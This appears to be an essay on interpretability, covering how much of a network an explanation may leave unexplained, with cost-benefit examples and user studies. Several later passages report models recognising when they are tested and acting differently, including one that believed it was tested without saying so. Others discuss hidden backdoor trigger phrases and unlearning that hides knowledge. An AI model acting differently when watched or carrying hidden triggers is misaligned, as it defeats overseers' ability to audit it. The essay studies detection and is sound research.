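The first 10 bits of the model shorten the rest of the description by 283 bits. After that, each extra bit in the model shortens the rest by only one bit, because the model is copying accidental details. The smallest model that reduces the total length to K(x) captures all the structure, and its size is the sophistication of x, here 10 bits. The other 717 bits are noise, which an explanation may leave out.

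This comes closer than any other proposal to a penalty that nobody has to choose. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) reports that sophistication comes out nearly the same whether the models are finite sets, probability distributions or functions. But with a narrower class of models, the result depends on the class. In *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026), what the best model leaves over counts as random only relative to the class of models considered. What an SAE leaves unexplained may therefore be noise relative to sparse sums of directions but structure relative to another class of models.

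Sophistication also needs a cut-off. K(x) depends on the programming language, so it would mean little to require that the total equal it exactly. The definition instead permits an excess of c bits:

soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : S contains x and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c }.

*Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) proves that for infinitely many strings, a small increase in the cut-off c lowers the sophistication by at least three-quarters of the string's length. For such a string of a million bits, the increase would reclassify at least 750,000 bits of "structure" as noise. Minimising c + soph_c(x) over c removes the need to choose a cut-off, but according to *m-sophistication*, no program that revises its estimate in only one direction can approximate this minimum, even within a very large error.

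Ordinary sophistication is uncomputable too. To be sure that no shorter program outputs x, we would have to know which shorter programs ever finish, and no general method can determine this. Compressing x gives an upper limit on K(x), but we can't tell how close that limit is, so we can't tell whether a model has captured all the structure. A long stretch without progress isn't a reason to stop either, because Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the total length can stay level as the model grows and then drop at almost any point. The total surprise for ARC's logic circuit behaved similarly.

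Another problem is that sophistication does not limit computing time. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, note that the output of a short program with random inputs almost always has low sophistication, because "a typical output of this program" is an adequate model of it. By the same reasoning, "typical weights from its short training program" would be a complete explanation of AlphaZero, and everything specific about how it plays would count as noise.

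A researcher at the Alignment Research Center suggests adding a series of longer programs that produce the network in less time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines structure as what an observer with limited computing power can extract. The output of a good pseudorandom generator is noise to such an observer without the seed, although a short program produces all of it. One can measure the boundary between structure and noise, but it depends on the observer's computer.

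### Many explanations of one network

More data can correct for a bad choice of language only if the competing explanations make different predictions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations of very small networks pass the same tests perfectly. One network, which computed the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs, had two hidden layers of three neurons each, few enough to check every possible circuit.

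They searched in two ways:

- Starting from circuits, they found 85 that gave the right answers when they removed the rest of the network. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. On average, a circuit had about 536 consistent readings, for a total of 45,543.
- Starting from algorithms, they tested two formulas for XOR: "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They looked for neurons whose activity matched the formula's intermediate steps, so that changing a step had the same effect in the formula and the network. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

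As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers but did not solve the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

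The circuit counts partly reflect a lenient test. They include circuits with unnecessary parts, and removing the rest of a network can create mechanisms the intact network does not use. Preferring small circuits would eliminate many candidates, but Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. The matches between formulas and neurons are harder to dismiss because they passed a test of intermediate steps as well as outputs. *Evaluating Explanations* also cites a case where two research teams published incompatible accounts of the same model. Even retraining an SAE from a different random start changes many of its latents.

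Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every network nevertheless has a unique "ur-explanation", the ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Their standard of explanatory faithfulness covers all the intermediate activations rather than a few logical steps, so it might rule out most of the candidates that Méloux and colleagues found. But the more closely an explanation matches all the activations, the more it resembles a copy of the network. Even if the ideal explanation is unique, someone still has to decide how far a shorter one may depart from it.

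Once researchers have fixed the unit and the tolerance, the smallest faithful circuit has a definite size even if several circuits share it, just as the shortest distance between two towns is a single number even if two routes are equally short. Those circuits can still leave out different things. If a network runs two identical mechanisms side by side, one explanation can omit the first and another the second. Reporting only the size of the remainder would hide this difference.

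### Explanatory virtues

If we cannot choose one explanation by size, other qualities might help. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect several from the philosophy of science, including accuracy, simplicity, fruitfulness (success on new data), unification (accounting for many observations together), falsifiability and the use of general laws. They argue that an explanation with more of these virtues is more likely to be true.

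Fruitfulness would settle whether the latent follows "French" or "frenglish", because new texts would show which is right. It would not help choose between two accounts of the XOR network that make the same predictions about every test, but unification might, if one account used parts that also explained other behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that researchers currently working on circuits mostly neglect unification, since they tend to study each circuit separately.

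Another virtue, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. An explanation E has it if no small change to E would increase

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E.

This is the penalised sum again, with the penalty fixed at 1, so it also depends on the choice of language. In the example, "French" scores higher than "frenglish" in the first language (−35 against −40) and lower in the second (−50 against −25). Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is still an open question. They also say that virtues can conflict, but they don't specify how much of one to trade for another. Their list is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in an explanation than for deciding how large it should be.

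### Conventional and purpose-relative penalties

The remainder does depend on a choice, but the choice need not be arbitrary. A penalty is conventional if nothing about the network or the intended use gives a reason to prefer it to the alternatives. The target of 50 active latents for robot-control networks seems conventional, and so is any noise variance assigned to a network that has no noise. A penalty is relative to a purpose if it could turn out to be wrong for that purpose. Fel and colleagues set their tolerance by measuring how much distortion a classifier could withstand, so a different result would have given them a reason to change it. The choice between AIC and BIC is also relative to a purpose, since it depends on whether the user wants good predictions or the true model.

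One way to make a penalty less arbitrary is to use the language that the audience already has. Aaronson and colleagues faced a similar problem when they measured the complexity of cream mixing into coffee. They had to blur the picture first, and they worried that the choice of blur would reflect the investigator's prejudices. They concluded that physics gives reasons to prefer some choices. Large features are easier to observe than small ones, and particles interact with their neighbours in space, so it makes sense to average over small regions. For a neural network, the choice can similarly be guided by which concepts the readers know and which directions the later layers use. Both count against "frenglish", unless the network turns out to use it. They can also conflict, because a network may rely on a feature for which people have no word. Some of the explanation's length then has to go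 to teaching the concept.

A user can also derive the penalty from the time it takes to check latents and correct mistakes. In the earlier toy layer with latents for French, dogs and code, if checking a latent takes a reviewer 10 minutes and each unit of misfit leads to mistakes that take 20 minutes to correct, the penalty is 10 divided by 20, or 0.5. This selects the latents for French and dogs. The time estimates need not be exact, because any penalty between 0.4 and 1.6 selects the same two. This approach measures size in minutes of reading, so it replaces the choice of a language with a fact about the reader. The user still has to decide which mistakes count and how serious they are.

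Researchers who do not know their readers' purposes can report the whole Pareto frontier and let readers choose. This avoids setting a penalty, but the frontier still depends on how they measure size. In the first language, both descriptions of the latent are on the frontier, since "French" is shorter and "frenglish" has fewer exceptions. In the second, "frenglish" is shorter and still has fewer exceptions, so "French" is no longer on the frontier.

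A more cautious policy is to keep only the conclusions that hold under every reasonable penalty. Algorithmic information theory provides a precedent, since its theorems hold for every universal machine, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes. Researchers can't go that far with explanations of networks, because some languages have a one-word name for the whole network. They have to exclude such languages, and the natural grounds are that no reader uses them and they serve no purpose.

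Within a reasonable range of penalties, some conclusions are much more robust than others. In the toy layer, any penalty below 2 admits the latent for French, but only a penalty below 0.4 admits the one for code. Similarly, in the study of how models copy tokens, changing the threshold would change the number of connections but not the finding about rare words.

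## How much may stay unexplained for a given use

Fel and colleagues decided how much of DINOv3 could stay unexplained based on what the explanation was for. People want explanations of networks mainly to show that a mechanism exists, to predict or steer behaviour, or to show that something harmful is absent. An unexplained remainder that is acceptable for one of these purposes can rule out an explanation for another.

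### One remainder, three uses

Suppose a chatbot computes a score for every request and refuses if the score is above zero. The scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. An explanation made of 40 latents predicts the scores but leaves 5% of their variance unexplained, so its typical error is √0.05, or about 0.22.

A researcher who wants to show that the chatbot has a mechanism for recognising requests about weapons can ignore the unexplained 5%. Switching off the weapons latent in the full network lowers the score on such requests by 1.5, while random changes of the same size lower it by only 0.1. Everything the explanation leaves out was still running during this test, so it can't overturn the result, though it may contain a second mechanism for the same job.

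SAEs have done best at discovering concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, contrast this with tasks where the user names the concept in advance. They describe a study of 113 such tasks, for example deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on an SAE's latents did no better than classifiers trained on the network's own activations. They suggest that one reason is that a reconstruction contains less information than the original. What the SAE leaves out therefore matters more for detecting a known concept than for discovering a new one, which a researcher can check by itself.

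Someone who wants to predict the chatbot's refusals needs to know how an error of 0.22 affects the decision. If the predicted score is 0.5, the prediction is wrong about 1% of the time, and if it is 0.1, about 33% of the time. When the errors are normal and independent of the predictions, the overall share of wrong predictions, p, satisfies

sin²(πp) = fraction of variance unexplained.

When 5% of the variance is unexplained, 7.2% of individual predictions are wrong. That is good enough to forecast how many requests the chatbot will refuse, because wrongly predicted refusals and missed refusals cancel out. Getting 99% of individual predictions right would require an unexplained variance of about 0.1%.

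Steering a network is harder than predicting its behavior because an intervention can change what the unexplained part does. For example, disabling the name mover heads in GPT-2 small activates its backup heads. Researchers who plan to steer a network should therefore measure the explanation's error again with the intervention in place.

Suppose an auditor has to show that no secret phrase makes the chatbot answer dangerous requests. A phrase that lowers the score by 4 and occurs in one request in 10,000 adds about 0.0001 × 4² = 0.0016 to the variance, or 0.16%, so the unexplained 5% could include about 30 such phrases. Reducing the unexplained share to 0.1% would rule out this phrase, but not one that occurs in one request in a million. An attacker who knows the phrase can use it every time, so no limit on average error is strict enough for this audit.

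The auditor has to examine the remainder itself, for example by listing the requests with the largest errors. About ten in 100,000 ordinary requests would contain the phrase, and each would have an error of about 4, or 18 times the typical error. But this search fails if the phrase never occurs in the data. The auditor then needs a limit on what the remainder could do for any input. Compact proofs and verified circuits provide such limits, but the examples so far involve very small networks.

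Testing behaviour alone can also miss what the auditor is looking for. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### Weighing a component against its cost

For prediction, the tolerance can follow from a cost-benefit rule: add a component as long as the expected loss it prevents exceeds the cost of finding, reading and checking it. In symbols, a component is worth adding if

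N × (fall in error rate) × (cost of an error) > cost of the component,

where N is the number of decisions that will depend on the explanation.

Suppose the chatbot's operator will make 10,000 predictions, each latent costs $10 to find, read and check, and doubling the number of latents halves the unexplained variance. The table shows what each doubling costs and saves.

| Latents | Variance unexplained | Wrong predictions | Cost of the doubling | Saving, $1 per error | Saving, $10 per error |
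|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 14.8% | – | – | – |
| 20 | 10% | 10.2% | $100 | $450 | $4,500 |
| 40 | 5% | 7.2% | $200 | $310 | $3,100 |
| 80 | 2.5% | 5.1% | $400 | $210 | $2,100 |
| 160 | 1.25% | 3.6% | $800 | $150 | $1,500 |
| 320 | 0.6% | 2.5% | $1,600 | $100 | $1,000 |

If a wrong prediction costs $1, the operator should stop at 40 latents and leave 5% unexplained. If it costs $10, they should continue to 160 latents and leave 1.25%.

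Applying the rule to one component at a time can lead us to stop too early, because some components are useful only together, like the facts about ARC's logic gates. The rule also works for audits, although the money may be better spent on searching the remainder than on adding another latent. If there is a 1% chance that the chatbot has a secret phrase, the phrase would cause $1 million of damage, and a search would find it half the time, the search is worth up to $5,000. The least reliable of these numbers is the 1%, which is usually a guess.

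Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the value of an explanation as how much it improves the expected result of a specified decision. They prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the network's input and prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is computed from that input and prediction. An explanation therefore has value only because the people reading it are not ideal reasoners.

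In one test, a reader had to decide whether a small language model's training data had included toxic comments, using an explanation made up of the one to five most important SAE latents. An ideal reasoner given only the latents would get almost all the useful information from three. Guo and colleagues used another language model, Qwen3-14B, to simulate a human reader. Its accuracy rose by 2 percentage points with three latents, 3 with four and 4 with five. An explanation that is long enough in theory can therefore be too short for its actual reader, though a simulated reader is weak evidence about people. The calculation also leaves out the time and effort of reading, which would favour stopping sooner.

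### How length and errors affect readers

Experiments suggest that longer explanations mainly slow people down. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan and colleagues gave people explanations written as short lists of rules. They varied the number of lines, the number of newly defined concepts and how often conditions were repeated. More complexity made people slower and less satisfied but had little effect on their accuracy. Extra lines slowed them down the most.

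Defining a new concept can shorten an explanation, but it also gives the reader one more idea to remember. Lage and colleagues tested this trade-off in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). They expected people to be faster with explicit definitions than with long clauses that contained the same concepts implicitly. In the 2018 experiments, explicit definitions had made people slower, perhaps partly because each definition added a line. Researchers who replace a group of latents with one named concept may therefore save the reader less time than the shorter description suggests.

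One of the example explanations had four rules and three definitions, whereas a pruned attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes. The finding that accuracy holds up may not extend to explanations that large, because people can also stop reading them. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) describes earlier work suggesting that users may not engage fully with a complex explanation if the effort seems to outweigh the benefit.

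Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied the accuracy of explanations instead of their length. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify graphs of a quantity over time. Highlighting on each graph was supposed to mark the part that determined the answer. Depending on the group, it overlapped that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice examples with feedback, people predicted 20 more without it.

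| Correctness of the highlighting | Average accuracy | Said they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 85% | 63% | – |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so explanations that were 70% correct were almost useless for prediction. The difference between explanations that were 100% and 85% correct was too uncertain to interpret. Even with perfect highlighting, only 23 of 51 people reached 80% accuracy, and about half of them could not name the AI's rule. These thresholds apply to one artificial task and can't be transferred to circuits or dictionaries. But many people believed they understood the AI when their predictions were close to chance, so researchers can't rely on readers to notice when an explanation leaves out too much.

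Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI assistance, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that the results of user studies often conflict.

### The dispute over complete explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), doubt that any explanation of a leading model can be both faithful and short enough to grasp. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they reason, a far smaller model could probably do the same work. Compression also loses the unusual cases, where risks often arise. They recommend studying broad patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists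 study the weather without tracing every molecule.

An explanation a thousandth as long as one terabyte of weights would still contain about 800 million words, at 10 bits per word, and would take one person about 27 years of full-time work to read. But nobody has to read an explanation from beginning to end, and many details of the weights may be accidents that need no explanation. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are not deterred from studying, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He accepts that current kinds of explanation may be inadequate and concludes that researchers should look for better ones. He also concedes that he had no example of interpretability making AI safer.

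A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points out that someone who consults an explanation one part at a time can't be certain of an answer without also knowing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it. Auditors face the same problem, and the objection about unusual cases applies most strongly to them. It applies less to someone who wants to demonstrate one mechanism or predict ordinary behaviour.

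Google DeepMind's interpretability team has stopped aiming for complete explanations. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025), the team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured its progress by reconstruction error and sparsity. It could not say how low the error needed to be, or what an SAE with that error could do. The team now recommends "proxy tasks", which are objective tests where success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal.

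The main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need to explain the rest of the model to show that a problem existed. If the rate had stayed at zero, it would have been much weaker evidence of safety, since the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested.

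Critics of this approach worry that it will crowd out work that produces understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability researchers will have to compete with methods that need fewer resources and ignore a model's internals, so the work that survives will be whatever scores well. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues for full understanding. He compares it to using a debugger, which can expose many wrong assumptions at once, whereas printing a few values from a program gives only scattered clues. He also expects people who know why a safety method works to better predict when it will stop working on future models.

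Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards this goal, although all current methods score zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can devise. He points to circuits in weight-sparse models with only about six attention channels and neurons. But such circuits can work differently from the model they came from. ARC has not fully explained even a network with 432 parameters.

Anthropic's position has changed. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the goal as something like a highly precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company's interpretability team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch fewer problems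 by reading what a model writes. Another is that investigators need to know why a model misbehaved in a particular case.

A partial explanation can be enough to flag a possible problem for someone to investigate, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that there is no problem. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

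*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives new support to the hope of full understanding. In it, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons in modern networks are understandable without an SAE. He estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. He says the figures are preliminary and depend on the chosen thresholds.

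If he is right, an explanation could use the network's own neurons and omit nothing from their activations. The unexplained part would be the neurons that nobody can describe and the interactions that nobody has traced. In a network with a million poles, 2–4% would be 20,000 to 40,000 poles. Leaving that many unexplained might not matter for predicting ordinary behaviour, but they could easily include some that respond to a secret phrase.

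### What to report

Baer and colleagues note that researchers measure the correctness of explanations in many ways and have no standard that applies everywhere. A percentage therefore means little without an account of how the researcher arrived at it. For the chatbot, an honest report would include:

- **The measure of misfit and its baseline.** The explanation misses 5% of the variance in refusal scores on ordinary requests, compared with always guessing the average score. It gets 7.2% of decisions wrong. (For an SAE, the report should also give the error outside any dominant direction.)
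- **The size.** The explanation has 40 latents, and finding, reading and checking them cost $400.
- **How the researcher chose both.** The explanation is for 10,000 predictions, at a cost of $1 per error. The researcher considered only doublings of the number of latents.
- **The frontier around the choice.** With 20 latents the unexplained variance would be 10%, and with 80 it would be 2.5%. A reader for whom errors cost more can then choose a larger explanation.
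- **What is known about the remainder.** The researcher read the 50 requests with the largest errors and found no phrase that they shared. Nobody has searched for phrases that do not occur in the data, or limited what the missing part could do in response to one, so the explanation is not evidence that the chatbot has no secret phrase.
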